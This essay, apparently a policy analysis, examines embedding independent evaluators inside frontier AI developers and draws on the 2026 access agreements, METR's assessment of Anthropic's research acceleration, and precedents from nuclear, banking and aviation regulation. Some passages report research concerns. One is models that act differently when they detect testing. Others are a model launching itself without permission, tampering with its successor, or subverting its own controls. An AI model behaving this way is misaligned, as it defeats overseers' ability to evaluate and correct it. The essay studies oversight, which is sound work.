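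In 2006, after more than thirty years of talking on and off with gravitational-wave physicists, Collins tested his own fluency in their field. A specialist set seven questions. One asked whether a laser detector could pick up an imaginary wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying circular. Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each wrote answers, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which were the physicist's. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

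Related experiments suggest that long contact with a group, more than cleverness, lets people pass as members of it. Colour-blind people, who have spent their lives talking with people who see colours, could pass as colour-seeing in written answers. People without perfect pitch, who rarely hear it discussed, generally failed to pass as having it.

The test had only seven written questions, and it covered what Collins could say about the physics, not whether he could spot a faulty measurement. An evaluator who learns to talk like a company's staff may also adopt their mistakes, such as a shared but wrong belief that a certain test is sound.

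Still, this is plausibly the kind of expertise an overseer needs. An official has to follow an argument between two engineers about whether to stop a training run, notice when an answer is evasive, and know whom to ask next, but doesn't have to be able to rescue the run. Managers of large scientific projects already work this way. Gary Sanders, a particle physicist, managed the building of the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors and later a giant telescope project, directing specialists whose work he could not have done himself.

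Embedded evaluators start with more technical skill than Collins had but much less time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's first assessment inside Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks, and included about fifteen interviews. METR's staff already knew how to test models, so they mainly had to learn how Anthropic does things. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* concedes that developers have far more context on their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly build up. But Apollo argues that investigating scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer, takes different skills from building models, and that evaluators can develop those skills by working with several developers.

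Collins's test could show whether an embedded evaluator has learned much. After three months, the evaluator and an employee from another team could answer the same questions about a training run, and 20 members of the team responsible could try to tell them apart. If the judges were only guessing, there would be about a 2% chance that 15 or more were right. An equally skilled evaluator who has read all the documents but never visited should also take part. If the judges couldn't pick out that person either, the months on site would have added little that shows up in conversation.

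### The agreements of autumn 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge in September. As Gyges quotes it, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both training and finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same.

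The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic also signed that month, sets a looser requirement. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise with an auditor who visits twice a year and reads what the company provides.

Apollo Research wants evaluators inside developers mainly because tests of a finished model come too late. Outsiders have often received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and could see its chain of thought on two of them. Developers may use a model internally long before release, and Apollo warns that a misaligned model might already have set itself running without permission or tampered with its successor. Late tests are also becoming harder to interpret. When Apollo asked another recent model, Argon,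 whether it was in a test, it greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Argon misbehaved much less often than its predecessors, but Apollo had less confidence in that result because Argon talked about being tested so much more. Outsiders could test earlier checkpoints remotely, but they would need to know which weeks of training to examine more closely.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations soon set out what they thought embedding should involve, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked developers to:

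- use evaluators who are independent and keep full editorial control
- embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public
- allow evaluators to publish their findings and evidence, with redactions only for a limited time and to protect a few critical interests
- protect evaluators from retaliation over unflattering conclusions
- grant access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff

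Most of these conditions would improve any outside assessment. The request for one-on-one conversations is the most relevant to tacit knowledge, and the developers' agreements differ considerably on such conversations.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six employees get company equipment, workspace and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic told its staff to treat them much like colleagues, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, such as customer data, privileged legal material and details of model architecture. Anthropic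 decides what falls into those categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

OpenAI signed with four organisations in November and gave each a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". The team will look for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit Transluce, describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

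| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Systems | Much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
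| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share as they would with colleagues | Researchers who can provide context | On site, but the announced terms don't mention interviews |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

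METR will also assess misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. METR can choose its own priorities within the agreed access, and it can sample checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but it may come closest to an apprenticeship, since Goodfire's researchers will be working on problems that OpenAI's staff also need to solve. If people pass on skill mainly by working together, Goodfire's researchers could learn more than any of the others. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers.

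Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that these terms fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He suspects OpenAI is retreating from the pledge, but hopes the pilots are a step toward keeping it. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides on each request, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

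The objection is right about the gap, but how much the gap matters depends on what the evaluators are trying to find out. Transluce can judge whether a test for deception works well largely from the test, the transcripts and the models. It would have much more trouble discovering that staff had stopped trusting the test. Anthropic's terms give METR a better chance of learning such things. Because METR is working with both companies, its staff will be able to compare the two kinds of access, though they will be asking different questions at each.

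### From the evaluator to the official

All these evaluators work for private organisations, so officials still have to learn from them what they learned inside the developer, usually by reading a report. An evaluator who has absorbed something that engineers can't put into words may not be able to put it into words either. If the evaluator can write it down, the engineers might have been able to as well, had someone asked them the right questions.

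The problem is less serious for many findings, because an overheard remark can lead an evaluator to evidence they can publish. For example, an evaluator who overhears that a team no longer trusts a test can look for the transcripts that show why, then publish an argument based on them without citing the remark. Apollo's terms with OpenAI encourage this, because Apollo can't publish employees' remarks on their word alone. If OpenAI refuses to attest to a remark, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule has some merit, since overheard remarks can be wrong, but it also means the public may never learn of an engineer's well-founded unease if no file backs it up.

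Apollo's research page suggests another way around the problem, in which an evaluator reviews sensitive material and reports only the conclusion. The official then has a reason to believe the developer's claim but little understanding of it. That may be enough for a yes-or-no question if the official has good reason to trust the evaluator.

A written report isn't enough when the official has a new question. Suppose an evaluator reports in March that a developer's monitoring catches nearly every attempt at deception. In May the developer wants to release a model trained by a new method, and the official needs to know whether the March finding still holds. The report doesn't cover the new method. But someone who spent the winter with the monitoring team may know that the monitors rely on long written reasoning, that the new method shortens it, and that two engineers were already worried about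 this. The evaluator could easily have written these facts down, but left them out because they didn't affect the conclusion in March, and no report can cover every later question.

Deeper access can also lead to more redaction, which leaves officials with less to read. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's spring pilot with four companies involved few important redactions, but that after METR's longer stay at Anthropic, the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public, and presumably any official without a separate agreement, will get a redacted version.

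### Who should be inside

Leicht proposes keeping the evaluators private but on call to government. A few people from an outside organisation would spend their days in each developer's offices and chat channels, with a direct line to the agencies. If something went wrong, the White House could ask them to investigate, or phone and ask what they knew. For the new question in May, a phone call works much better than a report because the official can ask follow-up questions and the evaluator can draw on things that seemed unimportant in March.

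Leicht prefers private evaluators partly because the American government lacks the necessary expertise, and partly because the evaluators' existing rapport with safety teams would help them learn. He also thinks placing officials in the daily life of private companies would be too intrusive. But he accepts that the government would need some capacity of its own to oversee the evaluators. It would need some even to make use of the phone call, since an official who doesn't know why shorter written reasoning matters won't understand the evaluator's concern.

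His plan also depends on terms that let evaluators speak freely to officials. If Apollo's restriction on publishing employees' remarks also covered phone calls, officials would learn little from a call beyond what was in the published report. The small number of evaluators is another difficulty. Gyges estimates that METR has about 35 staff, and doubts that more than a small fraction of them work directly on evaluating models.

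Peter Wills and Michael Bennett would instead rely on public supervisors, officials who can demand information and use discretion in acting on it. If such officials worked inside a developer, the agency that needed the knowledge would employ the people who absorbed it. They would still have to explain what they had learned to their superiors, but they could do so in conversations over months, without a company deciding what to redact.

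Supervisors with discretion also have less to explain. An evaluator who feels that a model is slightly off must persuade a distant reader that something is wrong, while a supervisor with the same feeling could order another week of testing. This is a sensible use of knowledge that nobody can yet put into words, because acting on a worry takes less evidence than accepting a reassurance. It works less well for serious measures, such as blocking a release or imposing a fine, because the supervisor would need reasons that a court could examine.

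Supervisors' legal powers make them effective but could also make them worse at learning from conversation. An engineer who knows that a casual remark may lead to a formal order has a good reason not to make it. Officials with these powers are therefore likely to be better at obtaining secret knowledge, while evaluators who lack them may hear more of what staff never thought to record. This favours some division of labour, in which evaluators work alongside staff and tell officials which files to demand.

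Secondments would move people between companies and agencies for a fixed period. Similar extended moves helped some laboratories learn to build the TEA laser. An engineer on loan to an agency could teach officials how developers run their tests and which excuses to distrust, without anyone writing a manual. An official on loan to a developer would gain interactional expertise and return to the agency, where colleagues could ask the official questions for years.

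These loans are better for passing on general fluency than knowledge of a particular model, which goes out of date quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, so an engineer halfway through a year at an agency might never have used the model under review. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because an engineer who expects to return to Google could hardly examine Anthropic's training records and might not be free to discuss Google's. Lending officials to developers instead avoids part of this problem, but an official who had spent a year at one developer might come to treat its habits as normal.

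An agency could start small by sending two or three officials to work alongside an evaluator such as METR for several months. The officials would learn enough of the language to question the evaluators properly, and the evaluators would learn which parts of their reports officials had misunderstood. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Whether the evaluators may talk to officials about what they couldn't publish will matter at least as much.

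## How large the gap is: one estimate and METR's weeks inside Anthropic

Putting people inside a developer is costly and intrusive, so it matters how much they would learn that they couldn't learn by waiting. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher outside the companies, estimated this with a thought experiment. He imagined choosing between a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know $n$ months from now and a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with all the private information that comes with it. He then asked how large $n$ would have to be for the two to be equally useful for making AI go well.

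Shlegeris's answer is about 2.5 months. The crystal ball covers rumours as well as published work, and he counts only the information that comes with the job, not advantages such as early use of new models. The median answer from the company staff he asked was similar. It is still a guess, and he would like someone to run a proper survey.

The figure also depends on who is choosing. Shlegeris talks to company researchers all the time and occasionally hears what sound like leaks. An official who only reads a developer's quarterly summaries would gain much more from the job than he would. But an employee learns only some of one company's secrets. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee closes more than half the gap between a researcher like him and the chief executive.

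### What insiders learn first

Shlegeris thinks insiders' advantage matters most in safety work. Little is public about how frontier developers do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, or how they combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes a model more capable. He would also like to know how people inside react to evidence of misalignment, and whether they would decide well under pressure. He points out that this last kind of knowledge is hard to judge from outside, though it isn't secret. Of the items on his list, it most plausibly requires contact with insiders. Some employees told him that inside information had moderately changed their views on misalignment, and others said it hadn't changed them much.

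Early knowledge of what models can do comes second. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner. Insiders can also be surprised, as ChatGPT's builders were by the public's reaction to it.

Shlegeris ranks secrets about algorithms and model design last, partly because openly downloadable models are not far behind the best closed ones. Commenters on his post disputed that, and one had the impression that companies had successfully kept many trade secrets. Shlegeris does want to know how much pressure training puts on a model's chain of thought, which METR had to ask Anthropic about twice.

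Most of this is secret, but a company could write it down if it chose to. So the 2.5-month estimate mainly reflects secrecy and gives little support to the idea that insiders' knowledge can't be put into words.

Shlegeris expects competition to force quick releases and shrink the gap for a while, after which it could grow a great deal. If AI speeds up one company's research enough to put it clearly ahead, that company will be under less pressure to release its best models. Outsiders would then see less of what it uses internally, and they might stop hearing gossip about it. More progress would also happen in each month of delay. Research that lagged by two months could be irrelevant by the time it was finished, and the public might hear of a decision only when nobody could reverse it.

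By August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) had reported that Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Outsiders could not try it, but they could read some of its test results. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, on a test of diagnosing problems Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 found the root cause in 62.8% of cases, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff.

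One commenter objected to comparing information alone. In reinforcement learning, a system can learn from its own actions ("on-policy") or from a record of someone else's ("off-policy"). The commenter argued that someone who could read everything in a laboratory would still gain less than someone who could run experiments there or ask their own questions of people who had. This is close to Ryle's view that people learn methods through practice and correction. If the commenter is right, 2.5 months understates the value of working inside. Another commenter suggested a disadvantage of working inside: employees who believe their company has the secret to some ability may ignore good research from elsewhere.

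### What METR saw and what it concluded

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, is the closest thing to a test of such estimates. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before, and how much of the change was due to AI. Its staff worked on this from August 12 to October 29, mostly before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in October.

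*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and interviews with staff. Bot Mutiny also lists data on headcount and AI use. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic offered more than METR had expected but could refuse individual requests.

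For this assessment METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. It had tested an early version of one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a separate evaluation. Based on API access, a questionnaire and a researcher interview, METR (2026) judged in September that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but probably could not fully automate AI research. METR could therefore assess a single model from outside, but to measure the company's pace it needed a series of internal models and the dates when staff began using them.

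Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The part of the evidence that readers can see comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared two slopes:

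$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per month since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per month before October 2025}}$$

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks' tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

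The 1.9 ratio also depends on Anthropic's earlier pace. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later change. If its true earlier pace was 20% higher than the index suggests, the ratio falls to about 1.6. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

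METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It described that figure as very uncertain.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, whereas the October agreement let it redact only particular categories. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much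 more than would be ideal".

### The same report in two versions

METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to July 15. Among other things, Anthropic had to decide whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress. It treats a doubling as an early warning that AI research may be about to accelerate uncontrollably.

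In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

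The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate but obscured how close the judgment was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

This could affect what an official does, because Anthropic plans to complete several precautions by the time it reaches the threshold. They include stronger security and a central log of all critical AI development, which AI would search for problems. Someone who had read only the public version might have seen no reason to ask whether those precautions were ready, while anyone with the private version could have asked in August without having spent time at the company.

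The private wording became public in November, nearly three months after the report came out. That delay is close to Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months, but outsiders learned the wording by waiting only because METR had read the private version and was free to discuss this part of it. Shlegeris also warns against treating a month as a fixed amount of information, since at twice the old pace, 2.5 months contains as much progress as five months used to.

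### What outsiders had already worked out

Some outsiders had come close to METR's conclusion from public information. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Writing code is only part of research, so research output need not have grown eightfold. But Kwa found that every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the quality of the code had not changed. Others at METR disagreed, and on Redwood's formula, doubling researchers' output would speed up AI progress by much less than a factor of 2.

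Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. From released models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding the internal models made this explanation, one of the main alternatives to a lasting change, much less plausible. The estimate itself changed only modestly, rising from about 1.7, which Anthropic had already published in a system card, to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz.

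Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result, and argues that others should not have been. People inside the companies had been saying loudly that progress was speeding up, and outsiders could have inferred that their private information supported this. That inference is reasonable but risky to rely on, because outsiders can't tell whether insiders' alarm comes from good measurement or initial excitement. When Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, they credited it with several major research contributions that looked smaller once the company checked.

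Readers could also do something with the conclusions that survived redaction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text. She asked how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Suppose better algorithms normally supply a fraction $a$ of progress, and growing computing power supplies the rest. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling the total requires algorithms to improve

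$$1 + \frac{1}{a}$$

times as fast as before. This is 2.5 times if $a$ is two-thirds and 3 times if it is a half, which matches the range Cotra suggests.

Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, speeding up algorithms by some factor requires speeding up labour by the square of that factor. Cotra widens the range for the algorithmic speed-up to between 2 and 3 times to allow for uncertainty, which requires a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. She then raises the labour figure to perhaps 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Redwood's formula for Mythos Preview gives a required labour speed-up of only about 5.3 times, mainly because it leaves out this effect.

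Cotra's figure is close to the average answer in informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff, who said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Both numbers are rough, so their agreement is only limited support for either. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and in May it had criticised Anthropic's survey of 16 staff partly because people answer such questions unreliably.

Cotra concludes that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. In its stock-market filing that week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which requires that the doubling be plausibly due to AI. METR's reasons for attributing most of the doubling to AI are redacted, so readers can't check the part of the argument that would settle the disagreement.

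### Secret, unrecorded, unstatable or unsettled

An official choosing between demanding documents from a company and placing someone inside it needs to know which kinds of knowledge METR gained. The published evidence is enough to sort these roughly.

| What METR learned | Why outsiders probably lacked it | What readers can now see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic thought its progress might already have doubled | Secret | The wording |
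| How unreleased models scored | Secret | The trend in the index |
| Whether anything was likely to slow the acceleration | Secret, partly unsettled | The conclusion, without the analysis |
| Why researchers were trying more ideas | Unrecorded | A few remarks from interviews |
| How staff interpret their own measurements | Unrecorded or unstatable | Almost nothing |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI | Unsettled | METR's estimate, and that staff disagree |

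Secrecy is the largest cause of the gap that readers can identify. Almost by definition, METR could put into writing any evidence that Anthropic could redact from a written assessment, and METR says this included most of the evidence it found most informative. METR also says some redactions were hard even to describe, but that was because a description might reveal the secret. Mowshowitz repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would address this part of the gap more directly than placing an official at the company.

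METR learned some of the rest by asking people. One researcher said that before AI could help, staff left some ideas untested because each experiment took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more. Nobody keeps a log of the experiments they decided not to run, so a demand for documents would probably have missed this. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Both remarks were easy to put into words, and METR could have heard them over the phone.

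The two researchers may also have been giving different answers to a question the company had not settled, and an official with unlimited access would have faced the same uncertainty. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

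None of the published findings clearly depended on knowledge that staff could not state. METR spent time with researchers who explained what the internal numbers meant, and may have picked up a sense of which ones to trust. That sense could have improved METR's judgement without appearing as separate evidence in either the published text or the redacted passages, so its absence there is only weak evidence that METR learned nothing of the kind.

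The subject of METR's assessment also favoured numerical knowledge, such as benchmark scores and computing budgets, which is easy to hand over. METR did not set out to study how staff react to signs of misalignment, which Shlegeris considers hard to judge from outside. A similar stay with the people who do alignment training might produce a very different mix of knowledge.

Anthropic also controlled much of this case. It invited METR in, could refuse requests, and decided what to redact. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that, while METR was at work, its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Evidence of rapid progress could help the share sale and strengthen the call for a slowdown. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's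 models, mostly for analysing the data. One case, chosen by the company under study, is not enough to determine what share of insiders' knowledge is secret, unrecorded, unstatable or unsettled.

In the next case, METR could add a column to its table of evidence showing whether it got each item from a file, from an answer to a question, or from working inside the company. It could usually do this without revealing the item. If nearly everything came from files, regulators would have a strong reason to demand the files. If METR kept finding important evidence that it would not have known to request, the argument for working inside the company would be much stronger.

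## Keeping embedded staff independent: nuclear plants, banks and aircraft

Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff may learn things they could not have learned from documents, but they may also begin to see the company as its employees do. Regulators of other industries have faced this problem for decades. Capture, in which overseers drift towards the interests or outlook of those they oversee, takes two forms. *Material capture* works through money and careers. For example, an inspector may be lenient with a company that could later offer a much better-paid job. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, considers deference a particular risk where companies can pay far more than the government, as frontier developers can.

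In *cultural capture*, an overseer who spends every day with a company's staff, and admires them, gradually adopts their idea of what is normal, even without any reward. This is harder to detect than material capture because the overseer's judgements are sincere. Overseers absorb these norms the same way they acquire tacit knowledge, so an evaluator who learns from a team which test results to worry about also learns which ones to ignore.

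### Inspectors who live near the reactor

Until 1978, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) travelled to nuclear plants from regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, and much of that reading records instead of watching people work, according to *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, a 1983 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. After a trial in the mid-1970s, the NRC began stationing inspectors at the plants full time. It now has about 150 of these resident inspectors, with at least two at every plant. They visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and ask workers whether anything worries them.

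Some resident inspectors told GAO that after a couple of years at a plant, they began to see patterns in the isolated faults they had found early on, which led them to deeper problems. Each fault could have appeared in a report, but an inspector saw the pattern by remembering them all. A well-kept database might also have revealed it.

GAO found little evidence that being close to the plants had made the residents less objective. The NRC had once suspended an inspector for 30 days for accepting free tickets from a utility employee, but that inspector worked from a regional office. Canada had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years without rotating them, and its regulator had not identified any lapses. This evidence is fairly weak because, as GAO also noted, the NRC had only limited ways to test objectivity, and cultural capture in particular could easily have gone unnoticed.

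Resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio knew of several warning signs but missed the serious corrosion behind them. In March 2002 the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, discovered that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. GAO reported in 2004 that the residents had known that cooling water was leaking faster than before, that filters were collecting rust, and that boric acid from the water was settling on the air coolers. FirstEnergy cleaned the coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though they had seldom needed cleaning before. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one resident photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid.

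The resident inspector didn't remember the photographs, but said he would not have considered them significant. He did not know what the rust and acid might indicate, and he assumed that FirstEnergy would deal with the lid before restarting the reactor. The leak was also below the legal limit of one gallon a minute. In 2000 the NRC adopted a process that kept minor findings out of inspection reports, so later reports did not discuss the signs. The regional manager whose staff oversaw the inspection of the lid that year said he had been unaware of the acid.

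The residents had the facts, but they needed help from someone who understood corrosion and had heard about all the signs together. More time at the plant might have made the constant cleaning seem even more routine. Their trust in FirstEnergy may have been a mild case of cultural capture, or they may have been too busy, since NRC officials said inspectors can't follow up every issue during a refuelling shutdown. Similarly, an evaluator inside an AI developer could hear that a team keeps rerunning a test and not realise why that matters, when a specialist elsewhere would realise at once.

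Residents were still short of specialist help twelve years later. In a survey by the NRC's inspector general, 88% said they had good continuity in their posts, but only 52% said they received timely, high-quality technical support. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, reports these results and recalls teaching one type of reactor to a new inspector who had spent 30 years working on another. The survey measured how well the NRC supported its residents. A count of the problems that residents found and operators had not reported would be better evidence of what living near the plant adds.

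### Examiners inside the largest banks

Dario Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent when he proposed embedded evaluators. The Federal Reserve assigns permanent teams to the largest American banks. In 2014, it had 15 to 20 people on each of the eight most important banks, according to Michael Bennett. Another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), keeps staff in the banks' offices.

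Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues (2015) describe the work of these teams in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*. Supervisors spend most of their time reading. The banks send them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on their business lines, risks and internal controls. A bank probably finds it harder to make these reports look good than to write a reassuring annual report, especially if its own managers rely on them.

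The supervisors also meet managers regularly and ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" The answer may reveal a doubt that nobody put in a report, or show that nobody had any doubts. So even this close form of supervision relies mainly on documents, and conversation helps supervisors decide which documents to question. AI regulators could copy much of this by requiring developers to send them the figures the developers' own safety teams see each week.

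In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described excessive deference to the banks and staff who were afraid to speak up. One person claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks. The people Beim interviewed already knew how badly things had turned out, so hindsight may have influenced their answers.

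Part of the trouble was inside the New York Fed, where staff looked for consensus before acting. An examiner can remain independent of a bank and still fail to persuade their own agency. Ten years later, in *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), GAO still saw room for improvement at the OCC, including in how the agency documented its decisions. Records showing who changed an examiner's findings and why would help an auditor check whether managers repeatedly soften them.

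After 2008, critics also argued that dedicated teams of supervisors had watched each bank so closely that they neglected the risks banks posed to one another. Regulators responded with stress tests and more "horizontal" examinations, in which they look at the same issue in several banks at once.

### Boeing's engineers as the regulator's delegates

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of the aircraft manufacturers' own engineers to check designs on its behalf.

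The sociologist John Downer argues in *Trust and Technology* (2010) that the FAA has little choice but to delegate many technical questions to aircraft manufacturers and judge whether the people answering them deserve trust. Deciding whether a test was realistic, or whether a calculation left out something important, takes tacit knowledge that officials lack because they don't build aircraft. If Downer is right, the FAA's dependence on manufacturers isn't necessarily a sign of regulatory capture, and replacing its officials would not end that dependence.

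The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly delegation can fail. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing had greatly extended what MCAS could do, but the FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know that it could act at low speed. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those staff.

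*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by a committee of the House of Representatives, also criticised the system of delegation, under which the engineers who acted for the FAA were employed and managed by Boeing. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

Downer explains why the FAA needed Boeing's engineers to interpret difficult evidence, but the most important missing fact could have been stated in one sentence: MCAS now worked at low speed and could move the tail about four times as far as Boeing had first planned. This fact was secret rather than tacit, and a strictly enforced duty to list every change to the flight-control software might have revealed it. An official who has to judge people therefore still needs the list of changes.

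Regulators who rely on a system card also depend on the company's own testers. They could anonymously survey those testers about whether they feel under pressure and what happened the last time they objected to a release. OpenAI's testers, for example, could have reported that the company overruled their doubts about GPT-4o.

### Remedies and the knowledge they cost

Bennett quotes Wills's list of remedies for capture, compiled from banking and other industries. Four are especially relevant to embedded evaluators.

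| Remedy | Kind of capture it targets | Knowledge it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation: move overseers regularly | Mainly cultural | What they have learned about one company |
| Cooling-off: delay moves from overseer to company | Material | Recruits who want to keep that option |
| Comparison: examine one issue at several companies | Mainly cultural | Some depth at each company |
| Peer review: have outsiders check the overseer's work | Both | Little, if they can see the evidence |

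Rotation has the longest record, and the NRC has repeatedly changed its limit on how long inspectors can stay at a plant. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) recounts that the agency first limited resident inspectors to three years and extended this to five in 1981. It dropped the fixed limit in 1984 on GAO's advice, then returned to five years in 1988. The limit is now seven years.

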